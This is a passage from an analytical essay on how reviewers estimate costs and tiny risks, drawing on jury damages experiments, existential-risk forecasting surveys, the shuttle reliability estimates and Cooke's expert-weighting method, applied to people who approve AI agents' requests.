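Bavli and Mozer scored awards by their mean squared error in dollars, which combines bias and noise. They treated the unguided group's median award as the correct one. In the main experiment, guidance reduced the error in every condition, including those with badly chosen awards. It did so again in the follow-up, though two of the reductions could have been due to chance.

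Much of the benefit came from preventing enormous awards. The share of punitive awards above $50 million fell from 5.2% to 0.9%, and the share of pain-and-suffering awards above $100 million fell from 4.1% to 1.3%. It made no significant difference whether people saw an average, a range or a list.

Guidance less reliably reduced the spread of ordinary answers. In the main experiment, several groups that judged pain and suffering gave more widely spread awards than the control group, measured as the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles. Bavli and Mozer attribute this to the wide sets of prior awards, which covered a much larger range than the middle half of people's own answers. When they used narrower sets in the follow-up, the spread fell in every condition. Narrow sets also influenced people more, whether the sets were well or badly chosen. An overseer may therefore trust five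 tightly grouped costs more than five scattered ones, even if someone picked them for being similar.

### How much does a bad choice cost?

Bavli and Mozer conclude that guidance improves accuracy even when the prior cases aren't comparable. That conclusion depends heavily on measuring error in dollars, because a few huge awards dominate the total error. In the group that set punitive damages without guidance, 13 of 249 people awarded more than $50 million. Even after Bavli and Mozer capped them at $50 million, these awards make up about 85% of the group's squared error.

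An award that is ten times too low adds little error by comparison. Bavli and Mozer also tried cutting awards off at a much lower level ($5 million for punitive damages) and using absolute errors instead of squared ones. Guidance still performed better, but these checks also measure error in dollars, so they too penalize underestimates lightly.

The results are less reassuring when error is measured on a base-10 logarithmic scale. The middle half of the unguided punitive awards ran from $100,000 to $3 million. If the awards followed a bell curve on that scale, their noise variance would be about 1.2. If people fully adopted prior awards that were ten times too low, their bias would be −1, which would add 1 to the mean squared log error. Guidance would then improve accuracy only if it reduced the noise variance from 1.2 to less than 0.2. If the prior awards were three times too high, the bias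 would add only about 0.2, so the noise variance would only have to fall below 1.

People probably moved only part of the way towards the prior awards, which would introduce less bias but leave more noise. The calculation is rough, but it suggests moderately wrong comparisons can still do more good than harm, while comparisons that are wrong by a factor of ten may not. An agent estimating the cost of an unfamiliar kind of job could easily be wrong by that much.

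The trial also can't show that the unguided median was right, and Bavli and Mozer don't claim it was. They chose it so that any shift in the typical award would count against guidance. This is a reasonable way to check for steering when the question is one of value. But if the question is factual, such as what a GPU job costs, the unguided median could be badly wrong, and the guidance might be meant to move people away from it.

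Participants earned 20 to 30 cents for reading a short case, whereas real jurors may sit through days of evidence. This weakens the experiment as a study of juries but makes it more relevant to oversight, because a reviewer who approves requests between other tasks may give each one about as much attention as these participants did. Guidance didn't seem to make people think less. Explaining the award was optional, and 78% of participants with guidance did so, compared with 72% of those without.

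### Arbitrary precedents

Mark Geistfeld, a law professor, argued in 1995 that if past awards were arbitrary, using them as guidance may ensure only that similar cases get similarly inappropriate awards. The same could happen if reviewers use last year's approvals to judge this year's requests.

Whether an early mistake persists depends on how closely people follow precedent. Suppose each new award is a weighted average, on a logarithmic scale, of the prior awards and the jury's own judgment:

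new bias = *a* × bias of prior awards + (1 − *a*) × jury's own bias

Here *a* is the weight on prior awards. If the jury's own judgment is unbiased, *a* is 0.5, and the original awards were ten times too low, the next set will be about three times too low. If courts then use only those awards as guidance, the set after that will be about 1.8 times too low. But if *a* is 0.9, the awards will still be more than five times too low after three rounds. If the jury's own judgment is biased, awards will drift towards that bias however accurate the first precedents were.

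Guidance built from people's past judgments can make their new judgments consistent, but it can't correct an error they all share. For questions of fact, an organisation can do better by showing reviewers what past jobs actually cost or how often past changes failed. For questions of value, it can at least have a group of reviewers judge some cases without seeing precedents, to check whether the precedents still match what people think.

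### Are real juries this erratic?

Real awards may be more predictable than mock ones. In *The Predictability of Punitive Damages*, Eisenberg and colleagues (1997) analysed awards from actual trials and found they could predict the logarithm of an award rather well from objective features of the case. Sunstein and colleagues accept this finding but reply that defendants pay in dollars, not log dollars. Awards scattered evenly on a logarithmic scale still include some ruinous ones.

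A logarithmic scale is better for judging how well people estimate, and a few very large awards probably had a large effect on the correlation of 0.42 between juries' dollar awards. But a company loses far more by paying ten times the usual sum than it saves by paying a tenth of it, and an organisation that approves a few hugely expensive jobs faces the same imbalance.

Anchors may explain part of the difference between real and mock awards. A real jury usually sets compensation before it sets punitive damages, and Sunstein and colleagues cite evidence that the compensation acts as an anchor for the punitive award. In their own experiment compensation was always $200,000, so it couldn't help participants tell one case from another. If real jurors scale up from compensation, their awards will be easier to predict, but not necessarily more sensible. The victim's loss is a poor guide to how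 much punishment a company deserves if, for example, outrageous conduct happened to do little harm.

Experience may also help. Bavli and Mozer cite a study that found awards for pain and suffering largely predictable in Taiwan, where judges set them. Unlike a juror, a judge sees many cases and can learn what sums are normal. A reviewer who handles requests every day might become more like a judge over time, as long as the requests stay similar.

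In mock trials, people award more when the plaintiff's lawyer asks for more. But Shari Diamond and colleagues studied real juries' deliberations and found that jurors often discounted the lawyers' figures. Jurors know that the plaintiff's lawyer wants a large award, and they usually hear an opposing lawyer argue for a smaller one. An overseer often sees only the agent's figures, with nobody to argue against them, so she may discount them less than jurors do.

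## Surveys and forecasting tournaments on small probabilities

People who estimate very small probabilities disagree even more widely than jurors who set damages, although probabilities can't go above 100% and damages have no upper limit. The same group can also give very different answers to two versions of the same question.

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters (people with excellent records of predicting near-term events) estimated the chances of global disasters and tried to change each other's minds. The median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6% and the median superforecaster put it at 1%, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023). The institute also surveyed 912 college graduates, who better represent overseers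 with no sense of scale.

### The same public, asked twice

The graduates first answered in percentages. In a follow-up survey, the institute showed people from the same sample the chances of ten events, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning in one's lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). It then asked them to estimate each risk as a "1-in-X" chance by filling in X.

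| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", after the examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The ratio between the two medians hardly changed. The median for AI was two-fifths of the median for all causes when people answered in percentages, and half of it when they answered in odds. These medians come from separate questions, so they don't show how any one person compared the risks. Still, the new question seems to have changed the level of people's answers while leaving their comparisons mostly intact.

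The follow-up changed both the answer format and the examples, so it can't show which of them lowered the estimates. The respondents had also thought about extinction before. Medians don't show how many people changed their answers. If slightly more than half of the sample had thought extinction fairly likely and the rest had thought it almost impossible, the median could have dropped greatly after only a few people changed their minds.

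Nobody can check which answer was closer to the truth either, because humanity's survival to 2100 would be almost as likely if the chance of extinction were 5% as if it were 1 in 15 million.

### Format or examples?

Readers of the institute's announcement argued about the cause. One expected the format to matter even with few examples, because people usually see percentages between about 5% and 95%, as in election forecasts, and see odds in connection with lotteries. To this reader, 0.1% sounds low and "1 in 1,000" sounds high, although they are equal, so someone who thinks extinction is possible but extremely unlikely might give very different numbers in the two formats. Another reader thought that a list of rare events would have a larger effect, by anchoring people's answers.

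The format explanation has some support, because the smallest whole percentage above zero is 1% and anyone who wants to go lower has to use decimals. With "1 in X", they can make a risk ten times smaller by adding a zero. But the graduates could use decimals, since their median for extinction caused by AI by 2030 was 0.001%.

People can also give percentages that are too high when there is a true answer. Navarro (2025), in *Some notes on probability judgement*, discusses a widely shared YouGov finding that Americans guess 21% of adults are transgender, when the true share is below 1%. Navarro insists that nobody believes the 21% and that it is a mistake to read such guesses literally. An error of this kind could account for a factor of about 20, which is far less than 750,000.

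The anchoring explanation also has a problem, because the typical answer of 1 in 15 million was lower than the newborn's chance of becoming president. People may have compared extinction with the examples and judged it less likely, instead of shifting their answers towards the examples.

The effect may be smaller for experts. An employee of the institute, speaking personally, said the size of the effect had surprised the team but had probably influenced tournament participants less, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. A critic replied that even a much smaller effect would matter, since a fall of three orders of magnitude would turn a superforecaster's 1% into 1 in 100,000.

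Weak evidence suggests that people with settled views change their estimates less, though it concerns the effect of hearing arguments, not of changing the answer format. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a survey of 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard about the dangers of AI. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanent disempowerment. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

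An experiment with four randomly assigned groups would separate the effect of the format from the effect of the examples. Existing surveys suggest how two of the groups would answer.

| | No list of rare events | List of rare events |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | about 5% | unknown |
| 1 in X | unknown | about 1 in 15 million |

People who get "1 in X" without the list should answer about 1 in 15 million if only the format matters, and about 5% if only the examples matter. If both matter equally on a logarithmic scale, the two groups whose answers are unknown should each answer about 1 in 17,000. One commenter proposed a similar test, in which people answering in odds would see only fairly common events, such as a die landing on 5.

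The experiment would need separate samples of experts and superforecasters to settle the argument about them. It should also include rare events with known frequencies, such as failures recorded in a company's logs, to show which question produces more accurate answers and not just lower ones.

### How far forecasters disagree

Tournament participants had months to think but still disagreed by many orders of magnitude. The highest superforecaster estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 was about 100 billion times the lowest non-zero estimate. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* excluded the most extreme answers by comparing the 95th and 5th percentiles of participants' non-zero answers. The 95th percentile was still 66,500 to 489,000 times the 5th, depending on the type of extinction risk.

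When answers are this far apart, the group's estimate depends heavily on the method used to combine them. Suppose one forecaster says 1 in 10 and another says 1 in 10 million. Their ordinary average is about 1 in 20, but averaging the logarithms gives 1 in 10,000. In the tournament data, the choice among common methods changed the combined estimate by a factor of 12 to 179.

The table shows superforecasters' and AI experts' median estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction. The two groups disagreed most about the nearest dates, for which their estimates were smallest.

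| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| College graduates | 0.001% | 1% | 2% |

The experts' median was 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only 8 times theirs for 2100. The graduates' median was a thousand times as high for 2050 as for 2030, but only twice as high for 2100 as for 2050. They may have expected AI to become dangerous in the 2030s or 2040s, or they may have chosen 1% because it was the next convenient answer after "practically zero".

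Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither group materially changed the other's views in four months of debate, although participants had incentives to share their best arguments. People who were very worried about AI also overestimated how worried others were. The experts weren't a random sample of their fields. About 42% had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which many people work on existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

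Some of the disagreement may come from people picturing different events. The tournament counted humanity as extinct if fewer than 5,000 people were left. Vasco Grilo, commenting on the institute's later plans, suspected that many forecasters were picturing something more like a disaster that kills 99% of people, which would leave about 80 million alive. Similarly, an engineer estimating the chance of "an outage" could be thinking of a slow page while her colleague is thinking of a day without payments.

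Different thresholds for a catastrophe also explain some of the gaps between surveys. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights (University of Queensland, 2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.3%. The panel's threshold was much higher, at the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population (Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*), so a person could consistently give both answers.

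Language models' forecasts vary less than people's. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), four leading models' estimates of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%, with a median of 6%. The human panel's median was 2%. Similar forecasts from several models shouldn't reassure an overseer, because models trained on much the same text could share a bias.

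### Good forecasters and remote risks

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and that both did much better than the college graduates. But as individuals, they did not beat simple rules that assumed nothing would change or trends would continue. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation.

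Superforecasters and experts both badly underestimated AI. Superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. One such miss could be chance, but across four AI benchmarks superforecasters gave an average of only 9.7% to what happened. The problem has persisted. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that in the summer of 2026 top forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems that year. People can therefore give unfamiliar events probabilities that are much too low as well as much too high.

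The participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of extinction risk. Among the graduates, the more accurate people tended to give lower estimates, but that doesn't show that the lower estimates were right. The tournament therefore gives an organisation no good evidence that a reviewer who predicts ordinary events well can also be trusted on very unlikely ones.

Ordinary questions are a very weak test of small probabilities. Suppose Grace gives each of 100 unrelated events a 1 in 1,000 chance, and Hugo gives each a 1 in a million chance. Grace's estimates imply a probability of about 90% that none of the events happens, and Hugo's imply 99.99%, so if none happens, the result hardly favours Hugo. It would take about 3,000 such events, none of which happened, to favour him by 20 to 1.

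Extinction offers no such series of trials. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a field with "slow accuracy feedback and elusive proxies for long-run outcomes". Some long-range forecasts can still show who knows more. *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997 over periods of up to 25 years, and found that specialists beat generalists at predicting the spread of nuclear weapons.

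The engineer is in a much better position than someone forecasting extinction. Her tool runs 400 times a day, or about 3,000 times a week, so she can soon use its logs to distinguish Grace's failure rate from Hugo's. She would need about 60,000 runs without a failure, which would take five months, to distinguish the agent's figure of 1 in 20,000 from a far lower rate.

### Scales for small chances

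An answer format for small probabilities has to let people distinguish between them without suggesting how small their answers should be. The table shows how two failure rates would look on several scales.

| Scale | 1 in 20,000 per run | 1 in 2 million per run |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 0.005% | 0.00005% |
| Whole percentages | 0% | 0% |
| Failures per million runs | 50 | 0.5 |
| Improbability Scale | 4.3 | 6.3 |
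| Failures a year, at 400 runs a day | 7.3 | 0.07 |

*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests that frequencies may be more useful than percentages for chances below 1%, because percentages then need decimals. But it warns against comparing "1 in X" figures with different values of X. Readers may take 1 in 700 for a bigger risk than 1 in 500 because 700 is the bigger number. This advice is about reading risks, but it also applies to forms that ask people to estimate them. An organisation could ask every reviewer how many failures she expects in a million runs, so that a bigger number always means a bigger risk.

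Expressing probabilities as frequencies helps only if people can picture the cases. In *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013), cancer experts found it very hard to imagine a hundred patients with a particular rare combination of characteristics. They were also uncomfortable marking probabilities on a line labelled only 0, 0.5 and 1, and seemed to space their marks to look neat. Choosing between lotteries took too long and involved situations they could hardly imagine.

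Logarithmic scales give each factor of ten the same space. *The Improbability Scale* defines a score as −log₁₀(*p*), where *p* is the probability. A certain event scores 0, being struck by lightning within a year scores 5.4, and winning the Powerball jackpot scores 8.1. The scores are short and easy to remember, but someone who doesn't think in logarithms could easily miss that an event scoring 6.3 is a hundred times less likely than one scoring 4.3.

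In 2000, Steven Woloshin, Lisa Schwartz and colleagues designed a compromise: an ordinary line from 0% to 100%, with a magnifying glass that enlarges the part below 1% on a logarithmic scale. People can mark a tiny chance without writing it as a number, but the enlarged section may lead them to think the answer belongs there.

People can also compare the risk with known events. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, proposed asking whether a risk is higher or lower than that of, say, being struck by lightning. People then only have to put two events in order, and a few such comparisons can narrow down the answer. The examples need to state a time period, however. The lightning figure in the public survey was the chance of being killed by lightning over a lifetime, while the similar figure on the Improbability Scale is the chance of being struck within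 a year.

Stan Pinsent, commenting on Morris's post, suggested asking first for the order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then for a more exact figure. He also proposed showing people what their answers imply when combined. Someone who puts the probability of extinction from all biological causes at 1% and from natural pandemics at 0.8% attributes 80% of the biological risk to natural pandemics, and may want to reconsider.

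In a more demanding version, respondents estimate a ratio, such as how many times less likely a risk is than death by lightning. These estimates are still subject to shrinkage, so the comparison event should be close in probability to the risk.

### Answers of 0% and 50%

Between five and eight superforecasters answered zero to each of the four extinction questions analysed in *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*. Some may have thought extinction impossible, while others may have thought its chance too small to be worth stating. The analysis left these answers out because a zero can't be averaged on a logarithmic scale. A form could distinguish the two meanings by offering both "impossible" and "less than 1 in 10 million" as answers.

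Wide answer bands lose the same information without anyone noticing. The lowest option in Kestin and Soares's survey was "under 5%", which they counted as 2.5% in their averages. For a respondent who believed the chance was 1 in 15 million, 2.5% is 375,000 times too high.

People can answer 50% to mean that they have no idea. Before the talk at Harvard, the median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band, labelled "roughly a coin flip", and only 17% of people were very or completely confident in their estimates. Some who chose that band may have been expressing ignorance, but we can't tell from the survey how many. The respondents had also chosen to attend a talk about AI wiping out humanity, so many may really have thought the chance was about even.

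A few people who answer 50% to mean "no idea" can dominate a group's average. If 10% of a group does this and the other 90% thinks the risk is close to zero, the average is about 5%, while the median stays close to zero. But the median also rises if enough people answer high for any reason. In an earlier American survey by Rethink Priorities, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1%, while the median was about 15%. A separate "I don't know" box would at least let people express ignorance without naming a number.

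### Testing the methods on known chances

According to Morris, people usually ignore tiny chances but give them too much weight when asked to think about them. The institute planned to test whether top forecasters could judge such chances consistently, and whether they were accurate in simulated worlds where researchers know the true answer. Two years later, its accuracy review still listed methods for improving low-probability forecasts as future work.

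Alexander reports that the institute is using the strategy game *Freeciv* to study how well AI systems forecast the effects of a change. Researchers can replay the game many times from the same point to see how often each outcome occurs. They could use the same replays to test which response scale gives the most accurate estimates of rare events.

Morris notes that some advocates of the precautionary principle would treat a forecast of 0.000001% as if it were 0.001%, in case forecasters can't tell the two apart. Pinsent objects that people probably make the opposite error more often, saying 0.001% when they mean something far smaller. If he is right, treating every tiny estimate as a larger one would make an organisation refuse many safe requests and catch few dangerous ones.

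## Track records of experts on rare failures and uncertain quantities

In January 1986 the space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, on the programme's 25th flight, and its crew of seven died. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures and managers the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

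People disagreed almost as widely about the main engines alone. An independent consultant put the chance of failure at 1 or 2 in 100, engineers at NASA's Marshall center at 1 in 300, engineers at the manufacturer at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management at 1 in 100,000.

One official had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for a mature rocket, because the count included failures from design errors that engineers find and fix in the first few flights. NASA officials objected that those rockets had carried no crew, and that on a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. The officials seem to have used a value judgment about how safe a crewed flight ought to be as an estimate of how safe the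 shuttle was.

### What the flight record showed

The shuttles flew 135 missions from 1981 to 2011, and two ended in fatal accidents, according to The Planetary Society's *Space Shuttle, the World’s First Reusable Spacecraft*. If the chance of a loss had been 1 in 100,000 on every flight, as managers estimated, the probability of two or more losses would have been about one in a million. At 1 in 100, it would have been about 39%. The record therefore rules out the managers' figure, but it is consistent with any constant risk between about 1 in 560 and 1 in 19.

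The risk changed over time, however. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used 30 years of flight experience to work out what the risk had been at each stage. The risk hardly fell over the first 25 flights, and fell substantially only after accidents had shown engineers where the dangers were. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report the resulting risk for the first flight, 1 in 12, and list analysts' estimates from different times.

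| Estimate | Chance of losing the crew |
|---|---|
| 1982, from engineering judgment | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983, with more use of failure data | about 1 in 35 |
| 1995, first in-house risk analysis | 1 in 131 |
| 1998, unpublished analysis | 1 in 234 |
| 2003 to 2010, full risk analyses | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |
| First flight, in hindsight | 1 in 12 |

The managers' log error, measured against 1 in 12, was −3.9, and the engineers' was −0.9. The engineers were far closer but still too optimistic by a factor of about eight.

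*First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy* (Pearlman, 2011) quotes a 2011 newspaper interview in which the shuttle programme's manager said there had been "no way to know at the time". That is only partly true, since the 1983 estimate was within a factor of three. But Benjamin and colleagues calculate that even a detailed risk analysis just before the Challenger flight would have put the risk about five times too low. Engineers already knew that cold could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the shuttle, as it did in the 2003 loss of Columbia. They underestimated both dangers, which Benjamin and colleagues attribute largely to overconfidence after earlier successes.

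This case shows that knowledgeable people in one organisation can disagree a thousandfold about a risk they all work with. It doesn't show that engineers usually judge risks better than managers, because nobody would have investigated the managers' optimism if the shuttles had kept landing safely. It also doesn't show that the managers lacked a sense of scale, since Feynman suspected that they were exaggerating, perhaps for an outside audience. Someone who reads "1 in 100,000" on an approval request can't easily tell a mistaken estimate from a convenient one either, and it would help them to know how the estimator's earlier figures turned out.

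### Cooke's classical model

In the late 1980s, the mathematician Roger Cooke developed the classical model, the best-known method for using such track records. An analyst asks experts about the uncertain quantities that matter for a decision, and mixes in calibration questions whose answers the analyst knows or will soon know. Each expert's answers to the calibration questions determine how much weight the analyst gives to that expert's other answers.

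Each expert gives her 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles for every question. An engineer who gives $500, $2,000 and $20,000 for the cost of a job thinks there is a 5% chance that the true cost is below $500, an even chance that it is below $2,000, and a 5% chance that it is above $20,000. Her numbers create four ranges, and over many questions the true values should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

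The accuracy score measures how well the true values fit that pattern. For *N* calibration questions, the analyst calculates

2*N* × the sum over the four ranges of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*)

where *s* is the share of true values that fell in a range and *p* is the share that should have. The score is the approximate probability that an expert whose percentiles were exactly right would get a total at least this large by bad luck. (Statisticians read it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom.) A score near 1 is excellent and a score near 0 is terrible.

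An expert could score well on accuracy by giving uselessly wide ranges, so a second score measures informativeness, meaning how tightly she concentrates her probability compared with spreading it evenly over all the plausible values. The analyst multiplies the two scores and weights each expert in proportion to the product. Here are three invented experts who answered ten calibration questions, with informativeness scores chosen for the example.

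| Expert | True values in each range | Accuracy | Informativeness | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 1, 4, 5, 0 | 0.68 | 0.5 | 0.34 | 52% |
| Jonas | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.31 | 48% |
| Kira | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 2.0 | 0.004 | under 1% |

Kira gave the narrowest ranges, but six of the ten true values fell outside her 90% confidence ranges. Her accuracy is hundreds of times lower than Ines's, and being four times as informative can't make up for it. In the usual version of the model, experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight.

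The analyst then averages the experts' probabilities using these weights. Suppose Ines thinks there is a 20% chance that a new job will cost more than $10,000, Jonas thinks 40% and Kira thinks 95%. The weighted average is about 30%, compared with 52% for an ordinary average.

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, advise analysts to take calibration questions from the same field as the real questions and ask them in exactly the same format, since skill at one kind of judgment may not carry over to another. Good calibration questions for an overseer of AI agents would be about the costs and failure rates of recent jobs whose bills and logs will arrive within days.

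Hanea and Nane also note that, for very small quantities, experts sometimes give 0% as their 5th percentile, and analysts usually fix this by adding a tiny number such as 0.00000001. This is harmless on a linear scale, but on a logarithmic scale it attributes to the expert a very specific opinion that she never gave.

### Do the weights help on new questions?

Experts' judgments clearly need some check. Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts* that fewer than a third of individual experts were statistically accurate in 33 professional studies between 2006 and 2015. In a typical study, the best expert's accuracy score was about 890,000 times the worst expert's.

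Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, compared performance weights with equal weights in the same studies, and performance weights scored higher in all but one. But that comparison used the same questions to set the weights and to test them, which favours performance weights. Researchers rarely learn the true answers to the questions a panel was convened to answer, so they have to hold back some calibration questions as a test.

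The early results were mixed. Robert Clemen held back one question at a time in 14 studies and found that performance weights did better in nine, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights across 28 studies, but no significant difference when they extended the analysis to 40.

Cooke objects that holding back one question at a time is unfair to performance weights, because each removal shifts weight towards whoever was wrong about the missing answer. In his example, one expert says a coin's chance of heads is 80%, another says 20%, and the coin lands heads and tails equally often. The experts deserve equal weight, which gives a combined forecast of 50%. If the analyst removes one tail, the remaining record has more heads than tails, so the first expert gets four times the second's weight and the combined chance of tails falls to 32%. The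 analyst then scores that forecast on the removed tail.

Colson and Cooke therefore used 80% of each study's questions to set the weights and the other 20% to test them, and averaged over every possible split. Performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42. They also shuffled answers at random among the members of each panel. The shuffled panels didn't reproduce the large differences between real experts, so those differences reflect skill and not just luck.

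These wins are scored on the product of accuracy and informativeness. On accuracy alone, performance weights did slightly worse on new questions, averaging 0.43 against 0.54 for equal weights. Their combined score was higher because their ranges were much narrower. An organisation that mainly fears surprises could reasonably prefer equal weights. Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both of the larger validations, though the data are public.

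Cooke and colleagues also tested single-number predictions. The usual approach is to average the experts' best guesses, for which they used the 50th percentiles. Its errors were typically 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted method, and 1.46 times as large as those of a method that averaged the experts' full distributions with equal weights and took the median. Performance weights therefore improved on equal weights by a factor of only about 1.13 (1.65/1.46). Most of the gain came from asking for a range as well as a best guess, which an organisation can do without any calibration questions.

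### Averages that one guess can ruin

One question in these studies asked how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The answer was 200. The best guesses of 48 experts averaged 533, but the medians of both combined distributions were close to 200.

Averages go wrong like this when a few people give enormous answers. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) reports that errors in experts' best guesses have very fat tails, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than under a bell curve. In simulations with such errors, an average may never settle, because another extreme answer eventually moves it. Cooke found that adding experts to a panel, or making it more diverse, then makes the averaged guess worse, but that both changes help when experts give probability distributions instead.

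The arithmetic is simplest for a family of distributions that mathematicians call stable. The typical error of an average of *n* answers is proportional to

*n*^(1/α − 1)

where α describes the tails and is lower when they are fatter. For a bell curve α is 2, so asking 100 people instead of one makes the error ten times smaller. If α is 1, asking 100 people doesn't help at all, and if α is 0.5, it makes the error 100 times larger.

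Other ways of combining guesses are less easily distorted than the ordinary average. Suppose a job will cost $2,000, and four engineers guess $200, $500, $1,000 and $4,000. The table shows how a fifth guess changes three summaries of the guesses. We calculate the geometric mean by averaging the logarithms of the guesses and converting the result back into dollars.

| Fifth guess | Arithmetic mean | Median | Geometric mean |
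|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | $3,140 | $1,000 | $1,320 |
| $1 million | $201,140 | $1,000 | $3,310 |
| $100 million | $20,001,140 | $1,000 | $8,330 |

In the last two rows, the arithmetic mean is about a fifth of the largest guess. Each time the fifth guess grows a hundredfold, the geometric mean grows by a factor of about 2.5 and the median doesn't change.

Cooke advises against combining single guesses in any way. That seems too strict for an organisation whose reviewers only have time to write down one number, since a few wild answers have little effect on the median. But adding reviewers won't bring the median closer to the truth if most of them share a bias.

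Taking the median also discards an extreme answer when it is right. The fifth engineer may have guessed $1 million because she alone noticed that the job would start a thousand copies of itself. The best of the early shuttle estimates was the pessimistic outlier of 1 in 35. Someone should ask for the reasons behind an extreme answer before discarding it.

### Training software engineers to estimate

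In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Expert Judgment*, Goldenson and Stoddard (2013) tested whether training can produce better experts. They ran the study at the Software Engineering Institute, a research centre at Carnegie Mellon University. Their 36 participants were mostly graduate students with some industrial experience, and 29 of them answered three sets of ten questions about real open-source programs, such as how many lines of code a mail server contained or how many years of work had gone into it. For each question, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the answer.

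After each set, participants saw the correct answers and discussed how to do better, for instance by thinking about why they might be wrong. From the second set on, they also got more detail about each program and a table of reference facts about similar programs.

| | First set | Third set |
|---|---|---|
| Ranges that contained the answer (median participant) | 10% | 70% |
| Error of the middle of the range, as a share of the true value (median participant) | 88% | 19% |

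An estimate that is 88% too low is about eight times too small, although an error of 88% may sound like less than a factor of two. By the third set, the typical error was small for people who lack a sense of scale. The participants were still overconfident, since fewer than the intended 90% of their ranges contained the answer.

The experiment can't show how much of this came from training. Participants received feedback, extra detail and reference facts together, the questions changed from set to set, and there was no control group. Some of the new questions may also have been easier. One participant noticed that the programs in the tables had about 3,000 to 4,500 lines of code for each year of one person's work, so anyone who knew one quantity could calculate the other.

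Seven people in the first group had practised the day before on general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Hoover Dam. They gave wider ranges on the software questions than the seven who hadn't, and more of their ranges contained the answer, but their estimates were no closer to the truth. Perhaps people learn to admit how little they know through general practice and learn what is normal from reference facts, but fourteen people are far too few to be sure.

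Reference facts also have to suit the task. At 3,000 to 4,500 lines a year, the 535,496 lines of the Bun port would take 120 to 180 person-years to write. Sumner estimated that porting them by hand would have taken about three. Translating a finished program is much quicker than writing one, so an overseer who relied on the rate for writing new code would have greatly overestimated how much money the $165,000 AI port saved.

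### The rule of three

People can't learn the rate of a very rare failure from experience if they have never seen one, but statistics can at least put an upper limit on it. If a tool fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. We can ask how large *p* would have to be for a clean record to be a 5% fluke:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

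Taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −3.00. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. By this "rule of three", after *n* runs without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*.

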